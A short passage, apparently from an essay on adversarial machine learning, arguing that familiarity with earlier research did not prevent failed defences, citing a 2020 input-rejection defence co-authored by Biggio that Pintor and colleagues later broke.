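These cases show that useful advice was available, but not that ignorance of it caused the failures. Reading the older papers would have shown the designers what to test, but they would still have had to attack their own defence as hard as they could. The Cagliari researchers knew this literature well, since they had written much of it. One of them, Biggio, still co-authored the 2020 defence that rejects unfamiliar inputs, and Pintor and colleagues later broke it.
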